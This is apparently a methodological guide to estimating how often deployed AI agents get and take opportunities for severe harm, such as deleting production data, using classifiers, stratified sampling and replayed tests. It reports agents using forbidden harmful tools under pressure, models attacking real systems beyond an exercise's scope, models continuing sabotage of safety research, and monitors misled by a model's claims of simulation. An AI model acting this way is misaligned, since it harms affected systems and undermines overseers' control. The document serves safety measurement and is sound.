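Two people applying the same definition should find the same opportunities. With rare events, the percentage of episodes on which they agree says almost nothing. Suppose two reviewers each find 12 opportunities in 40,000 episodes, but only 6 are the same. They agree on 99.97% of episodes and disagree about most of the ones that matter. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

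kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0.5 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The estimate would be about 38 deletions a month if we counted only the 6 opportunities both reviewers found, and about 113 if we counted all 18 that at least one found.

Agreement tends to be higher when the definition refers to something visible. Jiang and Colditz used rules based on which files and folders each command touched, without guessing at the agent's intentions. A separate language model applying the same definitions agreed closely with the rules' results (kappa was 0.95 for probing). When Zhang and colleagues compared their model judge with a human expert on 105 responses, kappa was 0.79 for whether the agent had misbehaved and 0.68 for how fully it had reasoned.

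Coders may also accept the same definition but disagree about which cases it covers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders count how many of 41 research papers involved altering an agent's history or surroundings partway through a run. One counted 22, and the other, which applied the definition more strictly, counted 13. Coders should work without seeing each other's answers. In another of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's checks, the coder agreed with an automatic rule in all 50 cases, but it could see the rule's answer each time.

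### Writing the definition down

Stix and colleagues designed their framework to reduce risk, but it also works as a checklist for writing a definition. It covers three things:

- **Deployment context:** What is the agent's job, in what setting, and could a failure spread to connected systems?
- **Affordances:** What could the agent do with each tool or credential, including things nobody intended, and does the task need it?
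- **Permissions:** What may the agent do without asking, and could it persuade someone to allow more?

If the agent can create some of its own opportunities, the definition should also record who created each one.

A written definition for the running example might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Severe action | Deleting live production records without authorisation |
| Deployment context | A coding agent that updates customer databases |
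| Affordances | A credential that can delete production tables |
| Permissions | The agent may change tables named in the task; its instructions forbid deleting any others |
| Reason to act | A failed update has left tables that could be leftovers or live records |
| Evidence | Only log entries from before the agent deletes a table or finishes |
| Unit | One episode, counted once, with the number of decisions noted |
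| Borderline cases | Backups count as production data; test copies do not |

Lia and Dipta's requirements for their planted messages are a good first check on a definition of an opportunity. The agent must be able to reach the message and have a plausible reason to act on it. Acting on it must be a real violation, and the agent must have enough information to decline. These conditions are hard to meet together. The researchers tried three versions of one message about a group in an app, and each failed. The first named a group the agent already belonged to, so acting on it would not have been wrong. The second named a group the agent had never seen, which was implausible, and the third named a group the agent could not find.

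A definition also fails if reviewers can apply it only after they know what the agent did. For example, if the definition is "the agent was in a position to cause serious damage", a reviewer is much more likely to notice such a position when damage followed. At the extreme, every recorded opportunity is an episode in which the agent acted, so p is 100% and q equals the incident rate. Epidemiologists call a related error immortal-time bias, which arises when researchers classify people by something that happens to them later. Jiang and Colditz avoided it by counting an agent's behaviour as a possible cause of probing only if it came before the probing.

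Milder hindsight bias can still make the estimate too low. Suppose reviewers recognise all 75 opportunities that ended in deletion but only half of the other 2,925. They would count about 1,540 opportunities instead of 3,000. Multiplying that by the 2.5% rate from tests gives 38 deletions a month, about half the true number. The company can check for this bias by giving one group of reviewers logs that stop just before the agent's decision and another group the complete logs. If the second group finds different opportunities at those same points, the definition needs rewriting.

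## Estimating how often deployed agents get the chance

In the running example, about 3,000 of the 10 million episodes a month contain an opportunity. Reading 40,000 logs by hand turned up only 12 of them, and with a count that small the true average could easily be 7 or 20. A language model can read far more logs than people can, but it makes mistakes, so the usual procedure combines the two:

1. Choose which episodes the estimate is about.
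2. Draw a random sample of them.
3. Run a classifier over the sample. This is usually a language model that reads each log and flags it if it seems to fit the written definition of an opportunity.
4. Have people read flagged and unflagged episodes without knowing which are which.
5. Correct the count for the classifier's mistakes.
6. Divide the corrected count by the number of episodes in the sample.

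The first step, choosing a sample, is easy to get wrong. The sample should include episodes that failed or that users abandoned, exclude the company's own tests, and cover a typical period. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 runs of coding agents from the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the 54,299 runs between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 were responses to requests for a code review, which hardly appear in the data at any other time. A sample from only those two weeks would consist mostly of code reviews and would not represent the agents' usual work.

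The unit also needs checking, because "session" means different things in different datasets. Richards and colleagues use it for one run of the agent, while in SyFI's *TraceLab*, another public collection, it means a continuous stretch of work that can include many requests. Richards and colleagues count about 39,200 requests in TraceLab's 4,265 conversations, so an opportunity rate per conversation could be nine times the rate per request.

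### Correcting for the classifier's errors

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real opportunities it flags, and its specificity is the share of other episodes it leaves unflagged. Suppose the company's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and the true q is 0.0003.

real opportunities flagged: 0.0003 × 0.9 = 0.00027

other episodes flagged: 0.9997 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00100

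all flagged episodes: 0.00127, or 0.127%

The flagged share is four times the true share, and nearly four in five flags are false alarms. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, dealt with the same problem in medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease. Their correction starts from the sum above:

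flagged share = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for q gives

q = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

q = (0.00127 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00027 / 0.899 = 0.0003

The accuracy of the result depends on how accurate the two error rates are. The table shows how the result changes if the company assumes 90% and 99.9% but one of these is slightly wrong.

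| True sensitivity | True specificity | Flagged share | Estimate of q (true value 0.0003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.127% | 0.0003 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.124% | 0.00027 |
| 90% | 99.85% | 0.177% | 0.00086 |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.077% | below zero |

An error of 10 percentage points in sensitivity changes the estimate by about a tenth, but an error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity nearly triples it or makes it negative. Specificity matters more because it applies to 9,997 of every 10,000 episodes, while sensitivity applies to only the other 3.

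The image-sharing company Pinterest has the same difficulty when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. They therefore write the classifier's prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, as long as it still finds enough real violations.

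Measuring specificity this precisely takes a great many hand-checked episodes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. Its classifier was right about 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, which implies a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. That rate is acceptable for estimating how often something common happens, but it is more than 100 times the q in the running example. Even if the company's reviewers checked 10,000 harmless episodes and found 10 false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. With a flagged share of 0.127%, q could be anything from zero to about 0.0009.

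The formula also doesn't help if the classifier never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125, but these notes didn't affect the result. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. Anyone making an estimate should find out how a classifier's judgements are turned into flags before treating an absence of flags as evidence of few problems.

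### Reading the flags and finding what the classifier missed

Having people read every flagged episode is safer when opportunities are rare. False alarms then take up reviewers' time but don't distort the estimate. Suppose the company runs the classifier on a random million episodes. It flags 1,270, and reviewers confirm 270 as opportunities. This gives a q of 0.00027, which is too low because the classifier missed another 30 opportunities.

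Those 30 are hard to find among 998,730 unflagged episodes. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of these, they have about a three-in-four chance of finding none, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 300 missed opportunities. Stratified sampling does better by dividing the unflagged episodes into groups, or strata, and having reviewers read a larger share of the groups where an opportunity is more likely. Each opportunity they find is then weighted by how much of its group they read, so if they read one episode in five, each find counts as five.

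In the running example, the permission records and error messages can define the groups. All the flagged episodes happen to have production access.

| Group | Episodes | Read | Opportunities found | Each counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,270 | 1,270 | 270 | 1 | 270 |
| Unflagged, production access, failed update in the log | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Unflagged, production access, no failed update in the log | 53,730 | 2,000 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
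| No production access | 940,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,880 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 4,770 | 276 | | 300 |

The estimate is 300 in a million, or 0.0003, and the reviewers read 4,770 logs instead of 40,000. By the definition, the last two groups should contain no opportunities, but permission records can be out of date and a log may not record a failed update in the expected words. The reviewers found no opportunities in the third group, but by the rule of three it could still contain about 80, so reading more of that group would be the best use of extra time. The 500 logs from the last group are only a check on the permission records. One opportunity found there would add 1,880 to the estimated total, and the company should investigate it before believing the new figure.

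Dobi and colleagues use a smoother version of this method. Each piece of content gets a chance of selection that rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model, plus a small constant so that the chance is never zero. Dividing each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that chance removes the bias towards risky content. Compared with sampling by views alone, this way of selecting content raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. Relying too much on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the fourth power of the score made the uncertainty range 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items that the score had rated as safe dominated the estimate.

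The table also shows that a classifier's error rates depend on the mix of episodes. The 1,000 false alarms are 0.1% of all harmless episodes, but 1.7% of the 59,700 harmless episodes with production access, where they all occur. A company that tested its classifier mostly on database work would get the wrong specificity for its traffic as a whole. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues draw the cases for human checking from the same random sample as the estimate.

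### How accurate real classifiers are

The closest published figures are for a classifier that blocks dangerous commands, a task similar to spotting opportunities. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of the ordinary tool calls in a sample of 10,000 and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The slower second stage, which reconsiders only what the first flagged, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

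The first stage has a lower miss rate, but it flags 8.5% of episodes, so a company that reads every flag would have 85,000 logs to read per million episodes. The company will usually need the second stage, and should use some of the time saved to look for misses.

These rates also apply to single tool calls. Richards and colleagues' agents averaged 46 calls per run. If false alarms were independent, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call would flag 1 − 0.996^46 = 17% of harmless runs. A classifier for estimating q should therefore classify whole episodes.

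Classifiers that read whole sessions still produce many false alarms. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents. The model reported 29,896, then checked whether the log supported each one and rejected almost half, leaving 16,118. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine. They also rated how completely the model had identified the breakdowns in 30 sessions, giving it an average of 1.77 out of 2. This rating is encouraging, but it can't be used as the sensitivity in the formula.

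### Why tool-call statistics do not give q

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' own software uses to access Claude. The calls came from agents built by thousands of customers, and nearly half were for software engineering. Claude labelled each call from its context. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, ranging from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Of all actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible.

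The 0.8% of API calls that were irreversible can't be converted into a share of sessions, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link calls into sessions. If every session had 46 calls, the share of sessions with an irreversible action could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those sessions contained nothing else, to 37%, if each contained only one.

A sample of calls also gives too much weight to long tasks. For example, a dataset might contain 900 customer-service episodes of 5 calls each and 100 coding episodes of 200 calls each. If each customer-service episode includes one irreversible call, which sends an email, and the coding episodes include none, then irreversible actions make up 3.7% of the calls but occur in 90% of the episodes.

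Some of the traffic was not real work. The group of actions with the highest average risk, 6.0 on a scale of 1 to 10, involved planting backdoors disguised as ordinary features to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, but it couldn't tell from a single call whether an action was real or part of a test.

The labels have errors too. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, so they checked the labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it labelled an action as having no human involved, but it sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is an upper limit. The 0.8% could be well off in either direction. If Claude wrongly labelled even 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, the true share would be about 0.3%.

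The main problem is that tool calls record only what agents did, and better labels would not solve it. An agent that could have deleted a production database but didn't made no irreversible call, yet its episode counts towards q. Counting opportunities requires the whole episode, because someone has to examine what the agent could have done at each point. Anthropic could do this for its own coding product, Claude Code, because it can link the calls there.

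### Estimating q without private logs

Researchers outside the companies can apply the same procedure to public logs. Richards and colleagues' collection is the largest with full prompts, tool calls and results. It includes failed runs, and developers did not have to opt in. However, it covers only public projects, and 98.8% of the runs with a recorded agent used GitHub's Copilot agent. Each run also took place in a fresh sandbox, a temporary environment separate from other systems. These agents will seldom have had access to a live customer database, so q for destroying production data is probably much lower in these logs than inside a company.

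*SWE-chat* (2026) has almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, including work on their own computers. The developers had to install a logging tool and publish the results, and Richards and colleagues think this favours successful sessions. TraceLab removed prompts, tool inputs and outputs before release, so it can show how often agents ran commands but not whether a command could have destroyed anything.

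Published analyses of such logs usually don't count opportunities. Tang and colleagues recorded a breakdown only if the developer objected to it. They found 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage, though the model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample. Even a perfect count of this kind would omit every chance an agent passed up, because developers have no reason to object to those.

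Incident collections have the more basic problem of lacking a denominator. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, so a company that discloses more will appear to have worse agents. Turning 44 incidents into a rate requires knowing how many episodes they came from and what share of incidents people reported. The rate would be 44 in a million if there were a million episodes and people reported every incident, but 4.4 in a million if there were a billion episodes and people reported one incident in 100.

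Counting entries doesn't help much either. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is one entry in an incident monitor, but it represents a study of nearly 700 cases. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for incidents in transcripts people shared online, and people are much more likely to share an alarming transcript than a dull one.

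A collection of incidents contains only opportunities that agents took, so it can't be used to estimate q or p. It can still help an estimator write a definition and test whether a classifier recognises known cases. Publicly listed cases tend to be obvious, so such a test will probably overstate the classifier's sensitivity.

Companies sometimes publish figures with a rough denominator. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or one per 20,000 to 90,000 runs. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, and all of them concerned what agents did when they had the chance, so the figure is closer to an incident rate than to q.

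Data on permissions can help estimate the first branch of the event tree. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code started with permission checks switched off, and that users approved 97% of the requests they saw. This shows how rarely a person would stop the agent, but not which systems the agent could reach. The article also reports that, among sessions a safety system had already flagged, unrequested harm at the level of production systems occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with an automated check. For manually approved sessions, that would mean 63 harmful sessions per million if the system flagged 1 in 1,000, and 630 if it flagged 1 in 100.

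An outsider who combines such sources should give a wide range for each branch of the tree and state which population each figure describes. Nobody outside the company knows enough to justify a single value for q.

### Signs that an estimate is wrong

The clearest warning sign is an estimate that jumps when the classifier changes but the agent's work does not. If the company moved to a classifier with a specificity of 99.95% and kept reporting the uncorrected flagged share, that share would fall from 0.127% to 0.077%, and opportunities would seem to have dropped by 39%. The remedy is to run the old and new classifiers on the same episodes. Dobi and colleagues do this whenever they update the model behind their risk scores, and they expect the two estimates to agree within the estimates' uncertainty. When a daily figure moves unexpectedly, they also relabel the same sample and send experts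 the items that most influenced the result.

Other signs to look for are:

- The corrected estimate is zero or negative, which means that the flagged share is no higher than the assumed false-alarm rate.
- One or two heavily weighted episodes supply most of the total.
- Reviewers find opportunities almost as often in unflagged episodes as in flagged ones. The denominator of the correction is then close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable.
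- The estimate changes when the company replaces the agent's model but gives it the same work. The new model may be creating more of its own opportunities, or the classifier may be making different mistakes on logs written in a different style. Reviewers can find out which by checking a fresh sample of the new model's episodes by hand.

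## Estimating how often an agent takes the chance

In the running example, testers gave the agent 200 opportunities to destroy production data and it took 5 of them, so p was 2.5%. To create opportunities, testers can build a scenario from scratch, replay a recorded episode from just before the decision, or replay it with one piece of evidence changed. The choice matters because the same model can take almost none of the opportunities or most of them, depending on how testers present them.

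### Scenarios built from scratch

In a built scenario, every run starts from the same instructions, tools and files. Testers know the opportunity is there and can offer the same one to any model. They also decide how tempting it is, which can make p much higher than it is in ordinary work.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) contains 979 scenarios, generated by language models, that involve dangerous work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Each scenario gives the agent a safe tool and a harmful tool for completing its task. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can finish only by using the harmful one. Until it does, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline or a shortage of money. The score is the share of runs in which the agent uses the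 harmful tool at any point. The table shows five of the twelve models.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmful tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

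Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini's rate is six times as high. For the last column, the researchers changed only the harmful tool's name. In one scenario, they replaced a name about forcing an escalation of privileges with one about enabling direct access to logs. The tool did the same thing and the warnings stayed in place, yet o4-mini's rate nearly quadrupled. When asked about the rule, the models said in more than 99% of cases that the harmful tool was off limits, so their answers would not have predicted any of these results.

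These rates apply to episodes where the safe method keeps failing and someone keeps demanding results. A company whose agents rarely work under these conditions would greatly overestimate its incident rate by using 46.9% as p.

The tools in built scenarios usually aren't connected to real systems. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a language model makes up each tool's reply from the tool's description. An implausible reply can reveal to the agent that it is in a test.

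Revising scenarios until a model misbehaves can also distort the estimate. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran 23 models through 11 simulated office settings, in 628,653 runs. Their first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. This kind of selection can inflate a rate by luck alone. Suppose testers write 20 versions of a scenario, run each 20 times and keep the one with the most deletions. Even if the true rate is 2.5% in every version, there is an 84% chance that the chosen version will show a rate of at least 10% (2 deletions in 20 runs). A fresh set of runs of that version removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't make the scenario typical of real work if the testers chose it for being tempting.

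The same problem affects comparisons between models. Anthropic points out that a lower rate for one model may partly mean that testers haven't found the setup most likely to make it fail.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore focused on how much each feature of a scenario changes the rate. They varied 12 features independently and measured each effect as an odds ratio, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Doubling the odds raises a rate of 2.5% to 4.9%, and a rate of 50% to 67%. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with what people wanted, telling the model to act independently, and telling it not to do things people would disapprove of. Findings like these can help an estimator decide which situations to test separately. The absolute rates are poor estimates of p because the scenarios were tuned to produce misbehaviour.

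### Replaying a recorded episode

A replay keeps the real task, including its clutter and history. In the running example, reviewers already found 276 opportunities when they read the company's logs to estimate q. Testers could run the agent once from the point just before each decision, on a copy of the database. This would give 276 different tests that all fit the definition of an opportunity used for q. If p is 2.5%, about 7 of them should end in deletion.

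An agent in a replay can also be carried along by what it was already doing. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. For the assessment, Anthropic replayed part of a run by Claude Mythos 5 and added a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and that action. Testers who start a replay too late may therefore be measuring how often an agent continues something it has already decided to do.

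The recorded outcome can also be unusual. Another Anthropic model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to 10 actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays.

Replaying one model's episode with another model starts the second model from actions it might never have taken. In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company's website while looking for a fictional target. In replays from that point, Opus 4.7 held back on the next turn about 17% of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 about 82%. Mythos 5.1 might not have gone looking for the website at all, so this doesn't mean it would attack the company 18% of the time. Anthropic cautions against reading such results as a measure of how likely the newer model is to misbehave. A model may also notice that someone else wrote its earlier turns,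 an ability that *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls prefill awareness. If it then acts differently, the replay is no longer a fair test of how it normally behaves.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models with both built scenarios and continuations. In its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, none of four Claude models sabotaged the work unprompted in 297 built scenarios. AISI then gave the models the beginning of a sabotage attempt that a separate model had produced. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The built scenarios measure how often a model starts sabotage, and the continuations measure how often it continues sabotage already under way. A company whose agents take over each other's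 unfinished work needs both rates, each multiplied by how often the corresponding situation occurs.

### Changing one cue

Testers can also replay the same episode in several versions that differ in only one detail. Any difference in how often the agent takes the severe action is then due to that detail or to random variation.

Anthropic did this with the Opus 4.7 incident. The exercise was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. After failing to find the user's name on the intended target, the model came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Anthropic replayed this stage of the run and recorded what the model did to the real company's system.

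| Version of the episode | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Added a domain record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Added a banner on the system saying access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

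More evidence that the company was real made little difference, probably because Opus 4.7 already believed it was. When asked separate questions during the attack, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It mostly held back once it had evidence that it lacked permission.

The 69% is too high to use as a rate of severe actions because most of those replays involved only reading. Looking at a public page is harmless, but downloading customers' data may not be, so anyone estimating the rate would have to decide in advance which kinds of reading count as severe.

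Across the four versions, the same model's rate of acting on the real system ranged from 0% to 69%. A value of p therefore applies to a model in a particular situation, and it means little without a description of that situation. In the running example, if some customers' databases display a warning against deletion, the company needs a separate p for those databases.

The effect of a cue also depends on the model. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. It stopped uploading a malicious software package by its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

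Inserting text into a model's reasoning can change its behavior even when the text is neutral. Anthropic added a sentence to the start of the reasoning of the model that had broken off its attack. The model backed off every time when the sentence said that the target was real, and never when it said that the target was simulated. But it also backed off in 14% of replays after a neutral sentence, compared with 5.5% when Anthropic added nothing. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports the opposite problem in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences placed in a model's reasoning had almost no effect there, while sentences that the model could plausibly have written itself had more. It is safer to edit what the agent receives, such as a tool's reply, and to include a version with an irrelevant addition of similar length as a control.

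### Where test results are likely to be biased

Evaluation awareness can bias p in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the estimate of p too low. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more after researchers removed their awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some scenarios.

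A model may also behave worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, its models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had treated the situation as fake in some way. In that case, an estimate of p from simulations could be too high for real work.

Researchers disagree about how large the bias is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

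Suppose the agent in the running example recognises 30% of the tests and never deletes anything in those. Its rate in the remaining tests is then 2.5%/0.7 = 3.6%. Whether 3.6% is the better estimate depends on why the agent recognised the tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the simulated surroundings. If a strange task makes the agent suspicious, the same task will do so in deployment, and 2.5% is still right. If an unconvincing tool reply makes it suspicious, that cue will be absent in deployment, and 3.6% is closer. Testers can look for remarks about testing in the agent's reasoning, but these give only a lower limit on how many tests it recognised, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

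Automated testers usually raise p. In many tests, another language model plays the user and writes the tools' outputs, often with instructions to look for misbehaviour. Anthropic expects its automated tester to produce higher rates than a fixed environment would. Souly and colleagues' tester could also go back to an earlier point and try again if the agent refused or said it was being tested. Each retry gives the agent another chance to misbehave, so estimates should count only the first attempt if deployed agents get only one. Testers can also lower p. Souly and colleagues' tester sometimes reworded harmless tasks to make them sound worrying, and the models then refused more often.

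The grader is the model or person that decides whether the agent misbehaved, and its errors matter most when misbehaviour is rare. In Souly and colleagues' study, a language model flagged some runs as sabotage, and every flagged run that human reviewers checked was a false alarm. In the running example, a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of the 195 harmless tests would add about 2 false deletions to the 5 real ones, raising the estimate of p from 2.5% to 3.5%. An agent's excuses can also mislead a grader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% without them. For deletions, testers can avoid both problems by having a program check whether the tables still exist.

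Finally, an agent may never notice the opportunity. If it doesn't open the list of tables, the test will usually end without a deletion, and testers won't learn what the agent would have done if it had seen them. Such tests still count toward p if the definition of an opportunity doesn't require the agent to have seen the tables, but they should be as common as they are in real work. In the running example, the agent sees the tables in 2,000 of its 3,000 monthly opportunities and deletes data in 70 of those 2,000, or 3.5%. It also deletes data in 5 of the 1,000 opportunities in which it never looks at the tables, for a total of 75 deletions a month. If testers showed the agent the tables every time, they would measure a p of 3.5% and predict 105 deletions a month across all 3,000 opportunities, instead of 75. If the agent saw the tables less often in tests than in real work, the estimate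 would be too low.

### How much 200 tests can show

Even unbiased tests leave a wide range when the agent seldom acts. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that range for small counts. If the agent acts in k of n independent tests, and s = k/n, the 95% interval is

(s + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

For 5 deletions in 200 tests, this is

(0.0346 ± 0.0237) / 1.019, or 1.1% to 5.7%

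The last column below assumes exactly 3,000 opportunities a month.

| Deletions | Tests | Measured p | 95% interval | Deletions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0 to 57 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 3 to 83 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.5% | 1.1% to 5.7% | 32 to 172 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.7% to 3.7% | 51 to 110 |

For zero deletions in 200 tests, the upper limit from the rule of three is slightly lower, at 1.5%, because the rule allows for error in only one direction.

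Anthropic doesn't state how many replays it ran with Opus 4.7, but the percentages fit 48 for each version. If that is right, the same formula gives an interval of 55% to 80% for the unchanged episode and 13% to 37% with the banner, so the banner clearly had an effect. With the operator's note, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

These intervals describe only the situations that the testers used. Two hundred runs of one scenario can give a good estimate of p in that scenario but almost no information about p in others. When Anthropic replayed a single turn from each of three incidents with Claude Opus 5, the model went ahead almost every time in one, about half the time in another and never in the third. A tester who had only one of these records could run it 1,000 times and get a precise figure that was badly wrong for the other two. Similarly, Anthropic notes that asking Mythos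 5 again about the same actions would have added little precision because the answers were so highly correlated.

A standard correction for repeated runs estimates how many independent tests they are worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if the scenario makes no difference and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. Suppose the 200 tests were 10 scenarios run 20 times each, and all 5 deletions came from one scenario. The correlation is then about 0.21, so the tests are worth

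200 / (1 + 19 × 0.21) ≈ 40 independent tests

The interval for p widens from 1.1%–5.7% to about 0.4%–13%. Even the wider interval is rough, because ten scenarios are too few to measure ρ well. With the same number of runs, the company would learn more about its overall p by running 200 different scenarios once each. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two versions of one scenario, as in the Opus 4.7 experiment.

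## Reweighting test scenarios to their natural frequency

Testers usually choose scenarios that are more dangerous than an agent's real work. Suppose the company in the running example runs a larger suite of 600 tests, 200 for each of three types of ambiguous clean-up. In a plain clean-up, nothing pushes the agent to act. In a hurried one, someone is waiting for the result. In a blocked one, every safe way of finishing the task fails. The company knows from its records how common each type is among its 3,000 real opportunities a month.

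| Type | Tests | Deletions in tests | Rate | Share of real opportunities | Opportunities a month | Expected deletions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 200 | 2 | 1% | 90% | 2,700 | 27 |
| Hurried | 200 | 20 | 10% | 9% | 270 | 27 |
| Blocked | 200 | 120 | 60% | 1% | 30 | 18 |
| All | 600 | 142 | 23.7% | 100% | 3,000 | 72 |

The raw failure rate of the suite is 142/600, or 23.7%. Using it as p would predict 710 deletions a month, but the last column gives 72, so p is 72/3,000, or 2.4%. The raw rate depends on how many tests of each type the testers ran. With 400 blocked tests and 100 of each other type, the raw rate would have been about 42% for the same agent.

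Testers still have good reasons to include so many dangerous scenarios. If the 600 tests had matched real work, only 6 would have been blocked clean-ups, too few to tell a 60% rate from a 30% rate. Developers also want to find weaknesses and fix them. Testers can keep the suite as it is and correct the average afterwards.

### The weighted estimate

Let f(x) be the natural frequency of a situation x, here its share of real opportunities. Let g(x) be its share of the test suite, and p(x) the chance that the agent takes the severe action in it. Then

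p = Σ f(x) × p(x)

p = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × p(x)

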